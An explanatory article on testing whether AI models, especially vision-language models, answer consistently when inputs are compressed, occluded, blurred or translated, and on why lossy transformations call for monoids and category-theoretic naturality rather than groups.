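# Testing whether a model behaves consistently when its input loses information

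## What does it mean to test a model's consistency when its input is changed?

In a consistency test, the tester runs an AI model on an input, changes the input in a known way, runs the model again and checks whether the two answers agree as they should. The test needs no list of right answers, which makes it attractive for systems whose outputs are expensive to mark.

A vision-language model accepts an image together with a written question. A user might upload a picture of a block on a slope and ask which way the block will move, then save the picture as a smaller JPEG file, ask the same question about it, and get a different answer. Is that a fault in the model?

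A model can change its answer when an image loses detail that people would barely miss. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recompressed physics images twice at JPEG quality settings between 72 and 95 out of 100, where the damage is barely visible. Two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, changed their answers on 43.6% of 429 images and 66.4% of 449 images, respectively. A single recompression would give lower figures, because an image was counted if any one of several recompressions changed the answer. Randomness in the models does not explain the result, because the team switched off random sampling, and a repeat of one complete setting reproduced all 1,040 outputs exactly. Stronger models changed their answers less often. With slight exposure changes and 15 tries per image, the rate was 9.6% for GPT-5.5 and 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

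A changed answer is weaker evidence of a fault in the model when image quality is low. *RECAP* (2026), a paper on visual reasoning, tests models at JPEG quality 70, 30 and 10, and describes the compression as nearly imperceptible at 70 and visibly blocky at 10. At quality 10, small print may be gone. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) degraded images in steps, combining blur, noise, JPEG compression and downscaling, until a model that had recognised the subject stopped recognising it. It labelled that first failure a failure of visual evidence. *RECAP* therefore attributes a lost answer to the model, while the second paper attributes it to the image. The changed answer alone cannot settle which is right, because a model that fails at some level of damage may just be poor at reading damaged images.

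Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, tried to separate the model's own failures from the effects of lost information. They scored a Qwen2.5-VL model on clean images, on compressed images, and on compressed images again after extra training on such images. They attributed the loss that training recovered to the model, and the rest to information missing from the file. The JPEG compression was severe, with settings between 1 and 6. On yes-or-no questions about which objects a picture contains, the score fell from 86.2 to 49.9, and training brought it back to 79.4, so most of the loss was due to the model. On a broader multiple-choice test, the score fell by 13.25 points and training recovered only 3.75. Better training might have recovered more, so these figures give a minimum for the model's share.

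How often a model's answers change also depends on the kind of question. In *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B heavily compressed images. Its answers changed for 6.7% of questions about whether an object was present and 32.6% of questions about a celebrity.

### Transformations and answer maps

A transformation is a rule, fixed or random, that turns one input into another. Let x be the original input, T the transformation, Tx the result, and f(x) the model's answer to some fixed question about x. *Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning* (Foster, Pukdee and Rainforth, 2020) allows any set of maps from inputs to inputs, with a probability of drawing each one. This definition doesn't require that x can be recovered from Tx.

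Invariance means that the answer stays the same:

f(Tx) = f(x)

Dimming a photo of a kitchen, within reason, should not change the answer to "Is there a kettle on the stove?" Equivariance means that the answer changes in a specified way:

f(Tx) = S f(x)

Here S is the answer map, the rule that says how the correct answer should change when T acts on the input. For example, if T mirrors a photo of a street and the question is which side the parked car is on, S swaps "left" and "right". Invariance is the special case in which S leaves every answer unchanged.

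The answer map S depends on the question as well as on the transformation. Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, studied tests that mark two points in a photo with small red circles and ask which point is closer to the camera. Painting the circles blue should not change that answer. If the question were what colour the circles are, S would have to change "red" to "blue". In their experiments, repainting the circles did affect results on the depth question: Llama 4 Scout scored above Gemini 2.5 Flash with red circles and below it with blue ones.

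Five transformations are common in practice, and each discards different information. JPEG compression discards much of the colour resolution, and also fine detail, because the encoder rounds away small variations inside each block of pixels. Occlusion discards whatever the covered area showed; *RECAP* imitates it by dividing the image into a 14 × 14 grid and turning 10% or 30% of the squares grey. Recolouring can discard any distinction that only colour carried, as when a greyscale copy gives a red wire and a green wire the same shade. Summarisation discards the original wording and every detail the summariser left out. Round-trip translation, into another language and back, discards distinctions that the other language does not mark. Finnish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so "she is a surgeon" may come back as "he is a surgeon".

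Compression can also add details that were not in the original image. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) describes tests with optical illusions in which two regions have exactly the same colour but look different to people. JPEG stores colour coarsely, which shifted the average colour of one region by a few steps. A colour-sampling tool then returned two different codes, so the model concluded that the colours differed, which was true of the compressed file but not of the original picture.

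### Lossy, or only without an inverse

A transformation is lossy if it permanently removes some information about the original input. If the transformation follows a fixed rule, this means that at least two different inputs produce the same output. Whether a transformation is lossy does not depend on file size. For example, when Chen and colleagues compressed simple monochrome images of text, the files grew.

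A transformation that loses information has no inverse, which is easy to confuse with the weaker property of having no inverse in the test suite. For example, a suite might append an irrelevant sentence to each prompt but contain no transformation that deletes it. This change loses no information, because anyone who knows the sentence can delete it. The standard mathematics of invariance uses groups, in which every transformation has an inverse in the group, so it fits neither case.

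Gaussian blur shows how the two properties come apart. The blur replaces each point of an image by a weighted average of its surroundings, with weights that follow a bell curve of width σ. One can describe any image as a sum of waves, and the blur multiplies the strength of a wave of frequency ω by

exp(−σ²ω²/2)

This factor is tiny for fine detail but never zero, so for an ideal image with unlimited precision, dividing each wave of the blurred image by its factor restores the original. The blur is therefore not lossy. It is injective, meaning that two different images always give two different blurred images. But no blur can undo it, because blurring a second time only blurs the image further.

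The inverse is also useless in practice because it is unstable, meaning that it turns small errors in the blurred image into large ones. Suppose σ = 2 pixels and a ripple's crests lie two pixels apart, so ω = π. Blurring multiplies the ripple's amplitude by exp(−2π²), or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹. A ripple of 200 grey levels shrinks to about half a millionth of a level, and restoring it means multiplying by about 370 million. An error of a thousandth of a grey level anywhere in the blurred image would then grow to several hundred thousand levels.

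An ordinary image file stores whole grey levels from 0 to 255, so saving the blurred image rounds the faint ripple to flat grey. An image with the ripple and an image without it then become the same file, so the transformation, now blur plus rounding, is lossy. Most of the loss in everyday image processing happens in steps like this one, where software rounds, clips or throws away samples.

### Consistency without correctness

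Two answers are consistent if they agree in the way the answer map requires. Correctness applies to a single answer, and either property can hold without the other.

A model that answers "yes" to everything is perfectly consistent under every transformation that should leave the answer unchanged. Foster and colleagues describe the same problem in training, where an image encoder trained only to represent altered copies of a picture alike can succeed by giving every picture the same representation. The training must therefore also push the representations of different pictures apart. Consistency tests have no such safeguard built in. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) counts a test item as visually stable when the entropy of the model's answers across the altered images is zero. This happens exactly when the model gives the same answer every time, even if that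 answer is wrong.

A model can also answer the original correctly and then fail on the compressed copy. Average accuracy may not show this. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right both before and after compression, its answers may all be the same, or at least 20 may have changed, with ten going from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right.

Such lucky corrections are fairly common. In the exposure tests of Jung and colleagues, the two open models were right on about 30% of the inputs that had flipped their answers. When a question has only one correct option, a flip to that option must replace a wrong answer, so about three in ten flips were improvements. A consistency score still counts them as failures. The team accepted this deliberately. When they tested a method for stabilising answers, they gave it credit for restoring a model's original answer even when that answer was wrong,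 because they wanted to measure steadiness separately from accuracy. This choice is defensible as long as nobody takes the score as a measure of how often the model is right.

### Testing without an answer key

Long before vision-language models existed, software engineers had to test programs whose outputs were hard to check. A test oracle is any mechanism that decides whether a program's output for a given input is correct. Many programs have no practical oracle, which engineers call the oracle problem. The right output may be unknown, as in a large simulation, or many outputs may be acceptable, as with a summary.

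One way round it goes back to a 1998 technical report, now available as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020). The report proposed building new test cases out of old ones that the program had apparently passed, with no assumption that an oracle was available. The tester relies on a metamorphic relation, a stated relation between a program's outputs on related inputs. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Datamorphic Testing*, illustrate it with the sine function:

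sin(x) = sin(π − x)

Suppose a program returns 0.964 for the sine of 1.3 and 0.951 for the sine of π − 1.3. The two sines are equal, and the gap is too large for rounding error, so at least one output is wrong. The tester can tell this without looking up either value.

The same reasoning applies to f(Tx) = S f(x), a metamorphic relation between two inputs. Let g(x) be the correct answer, and suppose that g(Tx) = S g(x). If the model is right on both inputs, then f(Tx) = g(Tx) = S g(x) = S f(x), so the relation holds. A violation therefore proves that the model got at least one of the two wrong, but doesn't show which. Satisfying the relation doesn't prove that the model is right, because two wrong answers can also satisfy it.

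In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) allow a relation to link any number of inputs and outputs. Their procedure has four steps: choose source inputs, construct follow-up inputs from them, run the system on all of them, and check the relation. In their example, a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative should give "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" the same label. This relation depends on the labels being coarse, since a program that predicted star ratings could reasonably rate the second sentence higher. Zheng and colleagues also note that language models can answer an identical prompt differently on different runs, even at settings meant to prevent it. A tester should therefore repeat the unchanged input a few times before attributing a changed answer to the transformation.

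A consistency test is valid only if correct answers satisfy the relation it checks, so Zhu and colleagues attach an applicability condition to each transformation. A face recognition program should still identify a person after an editor adds glasses to the photo, but they exclude that test for automated passport control, where travellers have to take their glasses off. Their experiment shows how hard such conditions are to get right. They made 13 edits to each of 200 portraits and tested four face recognition systems on the resulting 2,600 images, expecting a similarity score of at least 80 out of 100 between each portrait and its edited copy. Most systems should recognise a person with new hair colour or added glasses, but one of the edits changed a woman's face into a man's. A system that scores that pair below 80 violates the relation without clearly having made a mistake.

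The relation in the JPEG case has the same weakness. It is fair to require the same answer only if the compressed picture still shows what the question is about. A tester who has not checked this cannot tell whether a changed answer comes from a fault in the model or a fault in the test.

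## Why do lossy changes need a monoid rather than a group?

A photo often goes through several changes before a model receives it. For example, a phone app may crop it, a chat service may recompress it, and a user may cover a name. A theory of consistency therefore has to describe combinations of transformations as well as single ones. Groups are the standard tool for this. They come from the study of symmetries such as rotations and reflections, and they cannot describe lossy transformations.

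### Every member of a group is reversible

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its members. *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (Dean, Alonso and Mondragón, 2025) lists four conditions on this rule. Combining two members always gives a member of the set (closure). It doesn't matter how a longer product is bracketed, so (gh)k = g(hk) (associativity). One member, the identity 1, leaves every member g unchanged when combined with it, so 1g = g1 = g. Every member g has an inverse g⁻¹, with g⁻¹g = gg⁻¹ = 1.

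A group acts on a set of inputs when each member g turns every input x into an input gx, and two rules hold:

(gh)x = g(hx)

1x = x

By convention, gh means "first h, then g".

Now suppose that g sends two inputs x and x′ to the same result, so gx = gx′. Applying g⁻¹ to both sides gives

x = 1x = (g⁻¹g)x = g⁻¹(gx) = g⁻¹(gx′) = x′

so x and x′ were the same input all along. A lossy transformation that follows a fixed rule sends at least two different inputs to one result. No group that acts on the inputs can therefore contain it.

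Without the rule 1x = x, some lossy changes could count as group actions. The set whose only member is conversion to grey meets all four conditions for a group, with that conversion as its identity, because converting twice gives the same picture as converting once. But it doesn't act as a group on colour photos, because the rule requires the identity to leave them in colour.

Foster and colleagues argued that groups don't suit the transformations common in image training, partly because some of them, such as cropping, have no inverse. They also noted that the transformations may not be closed under composition, since a training set-up may allow moderate dimming but not the black image that results from dimming repeatedly.

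### Monoids and semigroups

Like a group, a monoid has closure, associativity and an identity, but its members need not have inverses. A semigroup need not have an identity either. *A tradeoff between universality of equivariant models and learnability of symmetries* (2022) defines a monoid action much like a group action. Each member of the monoid corresponds to a map from the set of inputs to itself, which can be lossy. Products correspond to applying one map after another, and the identity leaves every input unchanged.

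Requiring every change to have an inverse can distort the problem under study. *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* (2022) notes that earlier work on learned representations made every movement reversible by using two-dimensional worlds whose edges wrap around, so that an object leaving on the right re-enters on the left. Sizes, counts and prices don't wrap around. They are natural numbers, and adding a natural number to 3 never gives 0, so the paper works with monoids.

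The reversible members of a monoid still form a group, because if T and U have inverses, then U⁻¹T⁻¹ undoes TU.

The set of transformations must still be closed under composition. A tester who starts with a few transformations has to add every finite product of them, and *A tradeoff* calls the resulting set the semigroup they generate. These products can destroy far more information than any transformation the tester chose.

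### Covering patches of an image

Divide an image into four patches, and let T_A be the transformation that paints the patches in the set A grey. Each patch is either covered or not, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such masks, including the empty one. Covering A and then B covers every patch that is in either set:

T_B T_A = T_(A∪B)

The 16 masks form a monoid with the empty mask as identity. Masks can be combined in any order, and repeating a mask changes nothing. Combining the full mask with any mask gives the full mask again.

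Only the empty mask is reversible. Undoing T_A would require a set B such that A∪B is empty, which is impossible unless A is empty. Masks that cover more patches destroy more information. If each of the four patches can be plain black, white or grey, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible images. A mask over two patches reduces these to nine results, each from nine originals. The full mask turns all 81 into the same image.

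Real suites use larger grids, such as the 14 × 14 grid in *RECAP*, which has 196 squares and therefore about 10⁵⁹ masks. The masks that cover exactly 10% of the squares are not closed under composition, because applying two random ones covers about 19% of the squares.

### Blurring an image

A Gaussian blur of width σ followed by one of width τ multiplies a wave of frequency ω by both blurs' factors, and the exponents add:

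exp(−σ²ω²/2) · exp(−τ²ω²/2) = exp(−(σ² + τ²)ω²/2)

Two blurs in a row equal one blur whose variance, the square of its width, is the sum of their variances. For example, blurring with a width of 3 pixels and then 4 pixels is the same as blurring once with a width of 5, since 9 + 16 = 25.

Worrall and Welling (2019) point out in *Deep Scale-spaces* that Gaussian blurs, strictly, form only a semigroup. The identity would be an infinitely narrow bell curve, which is not a Gaussian. Adding "no blur", with variance zero, turns the semigroup into a monoid. No other member has an inverse, because combining blurs adds their variances, and two positive variances never add up to zero.

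Unlike occlusion, however, an ideal blur loses no information, and this affects the algebra. If blurring by variance s and then t is the same as blurring by s and then u, then t = u. We can therefore formally extend the monoid of blurs to a group by adding negative variances to represent deblurring, just as adding negative numbers extends the natural numbers to the integers. This extension is of limited use on actual images, since a perfectly sharp image is not the blurred version of anything. Masks can't be extended to a group this way even formally, because T_A T_A = T_A. If T_A had an inverse, multiplying both sides by it would give T_A = 1, which is true only for the empty mask.

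### Colour, compression and text

Some colour changes are reversible, while others lose information. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026) describes hue rotation as a group, diffusion (Gaussian blur) as a semigroup and clipped scalings as monoids. Doubling the brightness of every pixel is a clipped scaling if the software caps values at 255. Pixels with values of 130 and 200 then both become 255.

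Hue is a colour's position on a circle. Shifts of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees add together, wrapping around at 360, so they form a group with four members. A shift of 270 degrees undoes one of 90, and a shift of 180 undoes itself.

Rounding can make a hue shift irreversible. For example, the almost grey colours with red, green and blue values (101, 101, 100) and (100, 101, 100) have hues of 60 and 120 degrees. A shift of 90 degrees in the common hue-saturation-value system turns them into (100, 101, 100.5) and (100, 100.5, 101). If the software rounds halves upwards, both become (100, 101, 101), and no later shift can separate them. An error of half a level rarely matters to a question about a photo, so treating hue shifts as a group is still a good approximation.

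Conversion to grey cannot be reversed, even approximately. Together with the four hue shifts, it generates a monoid of eight members, consisting of the four shifts and each shift followed by conversion to grey. The order matters because shifting the hue of a grey picture does nothing, while shifting the hue before conversion can change the resulting grey. For example, with the usual weights for the three colour channels, bright yellow converts to grey level 226, but shifting it by 180 degrees first turns it into blue, which converts to level 29.

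JPEG compression, summarisation and round-trip translation are lossy too, so no group acting on the inputs can contain them. They also lack a simple rule for combining them, like the addition of variances. Compressing an image at quality 70 and then at quality 30 doesn't generally give the same result as compressing it once at any single setting, so the monoid generated by these compressions consists of sequences of compressions.

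### Invariance can force a constant answer

Suppose a tester demands the same answer after every transformation in a monoid, and the monoid contains total occlusion. Total occlusion, O, turns every input into the same all-grey image z. For every x, then,

f(x) = f(Ox) = f(z)

so the model must give the same answer to every image. The argument uses nothing about the model or its training, so no better model could escape it.

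A score based on this demand would reward bad models. Suppose the task is to say whether a photo contains a dog, and half of the test photos do. Total occlusion turns every photo into the same grey image, and the model must still answer "yes" or "no". A model that classified every original photo correctly will then change its answer on exactly half of them, while a model that always answers "yes" will never change its answer.

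The same reasoning applies whenever two inputs can end up alike. If T and U are any two transformations in the monoid and Tx = Ux′, then

f(x) = f(Tx) = f(Ux′) = f(x′)

In a group, if Tx = Ux′, then x′ = U⁻¹Tx, so x′ is a transformed version of x. Invariance under the four hue shifts therefore requires the same answer for at most four images at a time. In a monoid, transformations may have no inverse, so invariance can require the same answer for images that no transformation turns into one another. For example, if a photo of a red wire and a photo of a green wire both become the same grey photo, an invariant model must give the same answer for both, even when the question is what colour the wire is.

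The collapse happens even if the tester covers only one of the four patches at a time. Let x be a photo of a dog and x′ a photo of an empty beach. Replacing the top left patch of the dog photo with the same patch of the beach photo changes only that patch. Covering it therefore makes the old and new images identical, so an invariant model must give both the same answer. Replacing the other three patches in the same way, one by one, turns the dog photo into the beach photo, so f(x) = f(x′). On a 14 × 14 grid, the argument takes 196 steps, each covering only about 0.5% of the image.

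This second argument holds only if the model is invariant on the collages as well as on the photos. A suite that covers only patches of ordinary photos never tests the collages, so a model can pass it without giving a constant answer. But the argument does show what is wrong with the demand, because the right answer changes at the point where the last recognisable piece of the dog disappears. A tester can either drop the demand at such points or let the answer change with the input.

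### When an answer map exists

Letting the answer change means using equivariance, f(Tx) = S f(x), with an answer map S for each transformation T. A suitable S doesn't always exist, because S has only the answer f(x) to work with and not the input x. If two inputs have the same answer, S must treat them alike:

f(Tx) = S f(x) = S f(x′) = f(Tx′)

So an answer map can exist only if f(x) = f(x′) always implies f(Tx) = f(Tx′).

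This condition is also sufficient. For each answer a that f gives, we can pick an input x with f(x) = a and define S(a) = f(Tx). The condition guarantees that S(a) is the same whichever such x we pick. *A Mathematical Theory of Interpretation* (2026) proves the more general result that one can compute a quantity from a map's output exactly when the quantity is the same for all inputs that share an output.

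Answer maps combine in the same way as transformations. If S_T belongs to T and S_U belongs to U, then

f(TUx) = S_T f(Ux) = S_T S_U f(x)

so S_T S_U is the answer map for TU. If answer maps exist for the four masks that cover a single patch, they therefore exist for all 16 masks.

The condition applies to correct answers as well as to a model's, and bare class labels often fail it. For example, a cat's face might fill one photo 1,000 pixels wide, while in another photo of the same width, a cat 40 pixels wide sits at the far end of a garden. The correct label for both is "cat". When both photos are shrunk to an eighth of their width, the face is still easy to recognise, but the cat in the garden is a smudge five pixels wide. If the correct label for a smudge is "can't tell", no map S can work, because it would have to turn "cat" into "cat" for one photo and into "can't tell" for the other.

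Reversible transformations can also lack an answer map. Suppose the question is whether a ball is red. The answer is "no" for both a green ball (hue 120) and a violet one (hue 270). A hue shift of 90 degrees turns the green ball blue and the violet one red, so the answer stays "no" for the first but becomes "yes" for the second, and no single answer map gives both results. If the question asks for the hue instead, the answer map can add 90 degrees. The more the answer records about the input, the more likely an answer map is to exist. If the answer is a copy of the whole input, S is the same as T.

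For the cats, it is enough to record the label at every size. At full, half, quarter and eighth width, the close-up might be labelled "cat" every time, while the photo of the cat in the garden might be labelled "cat", "cat", "can't tell", "can't tell". Halving the photo removes the first label from the list and moves the others up one place, and the label for a sixteenth of the width becomes the new fourth entry. If the list continues indefinitely, this rule is an answer map.

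The same construction works for any monoid. Let F(x) be the list that contains f(Tx) for every member T of the monoid. The entry of F(Ux) at T is f(TUx), which is the entry of F(x) at TU. Transforming the input therefore only moves entries around in the list. The drawback is that the tester has to know the right answer for every transformed version of each input.

### Networks built on semigroups

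Worrall and Welling based a neural network on such a list. An ordinary convolutional network slides a filter, a small grid of learned weights, across an image and computes how well the filter matches at each position. If the image shifts, the map of matches shifts with it. Earlier researchers had extended this from shifts to other groups, such as rotations, by applying the inverse of each transformation to the filter. That doesn't work for shrinking, which has no inverse.

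Worrall and Welling left the filter alone and transformed the image instead. Let ψ(p) be the filter's weight at position p, and let L_s be the transformation that belongs to the member s of a semigroup. Their operation gives one number for each s:

(ψ ⋆ x)(s) = Σ_p ψ(p) · (L_s x)(p)

If the image first undergoes the transformation L_t, the result is

(ψ ⋆ L_t x)(s) = Σ_p ψ(p) · (L_s L_t x)(p) = Σ_p ψ(p) · (L_st x)(p) = (ψ ⋆ x)(st)

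This proves equivariance. As with the list of cat labels, transforming the image only changes which entry we read. The proof uses the rule for combining transformations but does not use inverses.

To apply this to shrinking, they needed shrinkings that combine exactly. Software that simply keeps every eighth pixel turns fine patterns into false coarse ones, a fault known as aliasing, so it has to blur the image first. Worrall and Welling assumed that a normal image already contains a slight blur of variance 1/4, measured in squared pixels, and required the shrunken image to contain the same amount. Shrinking to a fraction a of the original width then needs an extra blur of variance

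1/(4a²) − 1/4

which is 3/4 for half the width and 15/4 for a quarter. Halving twice should equal quartering once, and it does. The second halving blurs by 3/4 on a grid whose pixels are twice as wide, which corresponds to a variance of 3 on the original grid, and 3/4 + 3 = 15/4.

The network first makes a stack of four increasingly blurred copies of the image, for reductions by factors of 1, 2, 4 and 8. To compute the output for a reduction by 2^k, it spaces the filter's weights 2^k pixels apart and starts reading k levels up the stack. Later layers do the same with the output of earlier ones, without further blurring, because the stack already contains the blurred copies.

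In theory the stack is infinite, and cutting it off breaks exact equivariance. With untrained networks and an eight-level stack, Worrall and Welling measured a typical error below 1% of the size of the signal. The error grew sharply wherever a filter reached the end of the stack.

The gains in 2019 were modest on one task and large on another. When the network labeled small tiles of tissue as cancerous or healthy, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 88.1%, while an earlier network built for rotations reached 89.8%. When it assigned each pixel in street scenes to one of 19 classes, mean average precision rose from 49.99 for an ordinary network with the same number of channels to 63.53. A variant whose filters never combined different scales scored 64.78, so combining scales did not produce the gain. Worrall and Welling cautioned that other published networks scored higher than theirs, which were small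 because of limited computing resources.

Their tests didn't separate the effect of equivariance from other advantages, because objects had similar sizes in training and testing. Sangalli, Blusseau and colleagues (2021), in *Scale Equivariant Neural Networks with Morphological Scale-Spaces*, trained networks on one size and tested them on others. They also replaced the Gaussian blur and showed that any way of building the stack works as long as rescaling the image has the same effect as moving along the stack.

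One of their replacements was dilation, which gives each pixel the highest brightness in its neighbourhood after subtracting a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from that pixel. Dilations combine by adding their sizes, as blurs do. Another was closing, which fills narrow dark gaps by applying a dilation and then the opposite operation. Two closings combine into one of the larger size, so sizes 2 and 5 give size 5. Repeating a closing therefore changes nothing, and the same is true of masks.

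Sangalli and colleagues tested how well the networks could locate disks and stars in artificial pictures and tell them apart. The score was the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area, so 1 is perfect. At the training size, nearly all the networks scored about 0.99. When the shapes varied between a quarter and four times that size, the network with dilation scored 0.93, the one with Gaussian blur 0.88, and a U-Net, a standard network for such tasks, 0.70. A network using a stack of identical copies without blur also scored 0.88, so on these simple shapes the gain over the U-Net did not depend on blurring.

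A U-Net shrinks an image step by step and then enlarges it again. Sangalli, Blusseau and colleagues (2022) proved in *Scale Equivariant U-Net* that enlarging cannot be exactly equivariant to shrinking. If two images agree on every second pixel of every second row and differ elsewhere, shrinking them by keeping only those pixels makes them identical, so enlarging them afterwards gives identical results. But enlarging them first and then shrinking them returns each to its original form, so they still differ. Equivariance would require both orders to give the same result for each image, which is impossible.

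Their network was therefore only approximately equivariant. It was close to exact when the objects in an image were large enough to survive shrinking, an assumption they called reasonable for most datasets but never strictly true. They trained it to outline cats and dogs at one size and tested it at a quarter to four times that size, where it generalised better than a plain U-Net. It did worse on the largest images than a U-Net trained on varying sizes, until the team added a training method that randomly switches off levels of the stack. They also measured consistency directly, as the probability that a pixel gets the same label whether one rescales the image or the finished outline.

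These were small networks for narrow tasks, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. But the proof of equivariance doesn't depend on network size, and it shows that a theory of equivariance can be useful without requiring inverses.

### Algebras of actions

Dean and colleagues extended equivariance beyond image processing to an agent that acts in a world with a finite number of states. They treat two sequences of actions as the same if they lead to the same state from every starting point. The sequences then form a group exactly when every action is available in every state and every action has another that undoes it from every state.

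Small changes to a world can break these conditions. In a 2 × 2 grid with edges that wrap around, the sequences reduce to four different actions, which form a group. Dean and colleagues then put a wall between two neighbouring cells and let a blocked move count as doing nothing. This gave 26 different actions, which formed a monoid but not a group. The agent can still get back to where it was after any move, but no single action can undo a left move from both of the cells beside the wall. Moving left from one of them wraps around to the other, and moving left from there hits the wall, so both starting points lead to the same cell.

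In another of their worlds, the agent can eat an item, and nothing brings the item back. This world has 64 different actions if trying to eat where there is no item does nothing, but 20 if it is undefined. In the world with the wall, treating impossible actions as undefined instead of as doing nothing raises the number from 26 to 59. The algebra therefore depends partly on how the modeller treats impossible actions. A tester faces the same choice with an instruction like "repaint the red circle blue" when a picture contains no circle.

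Equivariance here means that the agent's internal representation changes in step with the world. If f turns a world state w into a representation, and a is an action, the condition is

f(a ∗ w) = a ∗ f(w)

where a acts on world states on the left and on representations on the right. Earlier work had stated this for groups. Dean and colleagues rewrote it in the language of category theory, where it becomes an instance of naturality, and found that the derivation never used inverses. The same equation therefore holds for monoids, and with one equation for each object it extends to small categories, which also cover actions that are only sometimes available.

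### What a monoid cannot express

A monoid action only contains maps from one set of inputs to itself, so any two of them can follow each other in either order. Many useful transformations change the type of input. Speech recognition turns a recording into text, and captioning turns a photo into a sentence. We can transcribe a recording and then summarise the transcript, but we can't transcribe a summary. Putting all recordings, photos and texts into one large set would restore the monoid, but we would then have to define what transcribing a photo means. A category avoids this because each of its arrows has fixed start and end types. In *Categorical Equivariant Deep Learning*, Maruyama (2025) builds neural networks on this basis and defines equivariance as naturality.

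Random transformations don't fit the definition either. A translation system that samples its words may return a different text each time, so Tx is a probability distribution over inputs rather than a single input. The monoid can act on distributions instead, but then the consistency condition has to compare distributions of answers, and a single pair of answers can no longer refute it. *Stochastic Neural Network Symmetrisation in Markov Categories* (2024) defines group actions and equivariance in Markov categories, whose arrows can be random maps.

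Some transformations apply to only some inputs. Cropping an image to 512 × 512 pixels requires an image at least that large, and an editor can add glasses only to a picture with a face in it. A shift is also only partly defined on an image with edges, because it pushes some content out of the frame. *Theory for groupoid equivariant neural networks* (2026) treats such shifts as partial transformations, which move some regions of the image onto others, and describes them with a groupoid, a category in which every arrow has an inverse. A groupoid can handle partial shifts and rotations but, like a group, it excludes lossy transformations. A lossy transformation that applies to only some inputs therefore needs a category whose arrows may lack inverses.

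## What does category theory add, and can it be turned into a test?

Category theory can describe changes from one kind of input to another. It also gives consistency a single definition, naturality, which includes equivariance for groups and monoids as special cases. Researchers have so far used category theory mainly to design neural networks. A tester can use naturality to decide what to measure, but the definition doesn't supply the right answers.

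### Three kinds of text

Suppose an engineering firm writes reports about equipment failures. One program summarises each report in English, and another translates the summary into German. This gives three kinds of text: full reports (R), English summaries (E) and German summaries (G). The summarising program is an arrow s from R to E, and the translating program is an arrow t from E to G.

In *Position*, Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (2024) propose category theory as a general framework for neural network design. They define a category as a set of objects and arrows that lead from one object to another. Every object has an identity arrow, which stands for doing nothing. Two arrows have a composite whenever one ends where the other begins, and the bracketing of longer composites doesn't matter. The example has six arrows: three identities, s, t and the composite ts, which leads from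 R to G. The composite st doesn't exist, because the summariser doesn't accept German summaries. No arrow leads back from E to R, and the definition doesn't require one.

So far the arrows are only names. A functor assigns a set to each object and a map between sets to each arrow. Each identity arrow gets the map that changes nothing, and a composite of arrows gets the composite of their maps. The example needs two functors. The first, the data functor X, sends R to the set of all reports, E and G to the sets of all summaries in their respective languages, and s and t to the two programs.

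The answer functor Y depends on the question. Suppose the question is when the pump failed, and the summariser always keeps the month and year but drops the day. The possible answers are then full dates for R, a month and year in English for E, and a month and year in German for G. The answer map for s turns "14 March 2024" into "March 2024", and the answer map for t turns "March 2024" into "März 2024".

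### The naturality square

The model supplies one map for each object: f_R answers the question for full reports, f_E for English summaries and f_G for German ones. A single language model can play all three parts. The three maps form a natural transformation from X to Y if they satisfy one equation for every arrow. For s, the equation is

f_E(sx) = S_s f_R(x)

where x is a report, sx its summary and S_s the answer map for s. This is f(Tx) = S f(x) again, except that the inputs and answers on the two sides may now be of different kinds.

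The equation can be drawn as a square, with reports at the top left, answers about reports at the top right, summaries at the bottom left and answers about summaries at the bottom right. The model is the top and bottom edges, going left to right, while the summariser goes down the left side and the answer map goes down the right. To get from a report to an answer about its summary, one can either summarise the report and then ask the model, or ask the model about the report and then drop the day from its answer. Naturality means that both routes always give the same answer. If the model answers "14 March 2024" for the report but "April 2024" for its summary, the square fails for that report, because dropping the day gives "March 2024".

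Another program, u, translates German summaries back into English. The composite ut is round-trip translation, an arrow from E to itself, but it isn't the identity because the wording may change. Its answer map turns "March 2024" into "März 2024" and back, so the round trip should leave the answer to this question unchanged.

In a category with only one object, every arrow starts and ends at that object, so any two arrows can be composed and the arrows form a monoid. If every arrow also has an inverse, they form a group. The 16 masks from the four-patch example are the arrows of a one-object category. Gavranović and colleagues note that a functor from such a category to sets is the same as a monoid action, and that a natural transformation between two such functors is the same as an equivariant map. A partial order, such as a hierarchy, is also a category, with at most one arrow between any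 two objects.

### Networks that satisfy naturality by design

Maruyama built a theory of neural networks on this definition. The inputs and outputs of each layer are feature functors. For each object, a feature functor specifies a space of positions, such as the moments in a recording, and a fixed number of feature values at each position. For each arrow u from b to a, it specifies how features on a become features on b. The arrows therefore point against the flow of data. For example, taking features from a report to its summary requires an arrow from the summary to the report. This convention doesn't change the naturality square.

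The basic layer is the category convolution. If there are finitely many arrows and each object has a single position, its output at the object a is

(Lz)_a = β_a + Σ K(u) Z(u)z

where the sum runs over all arrows u that end at a. Here z stands for the features at a, Z(u)z for the same features after transport along u, K(u) for a matrix of learned weights, and β_a for a constant. In the report example, three arrows end at R: its identity, one from the English summary and one from the German summary. The layer therefore adds up weighted features of all three versions of the text. At G, only the identity arrives, so the layer reads only the German summary. If the arrows are the shifts of an image, the sum is an ordinary convolution.

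For every arrow, the weights must satisfy a naturality equation that links the weights at different objects. The nonlinear steps in between multiply all the features at a position by a single number, which the network computes in a way that also satisfies naturality.

Maruyama's universal approximation theorem shows that such networks can approximate any continuous equivariant map on any finite collection of objects and any compact set of inputs at each object. For any tolerance ε, some network of finite depth stays within ε of the map on all those inputs. Building in naturality therefore rules out no continuous natural map. The theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network, and it doesn't apply to models built in another way.

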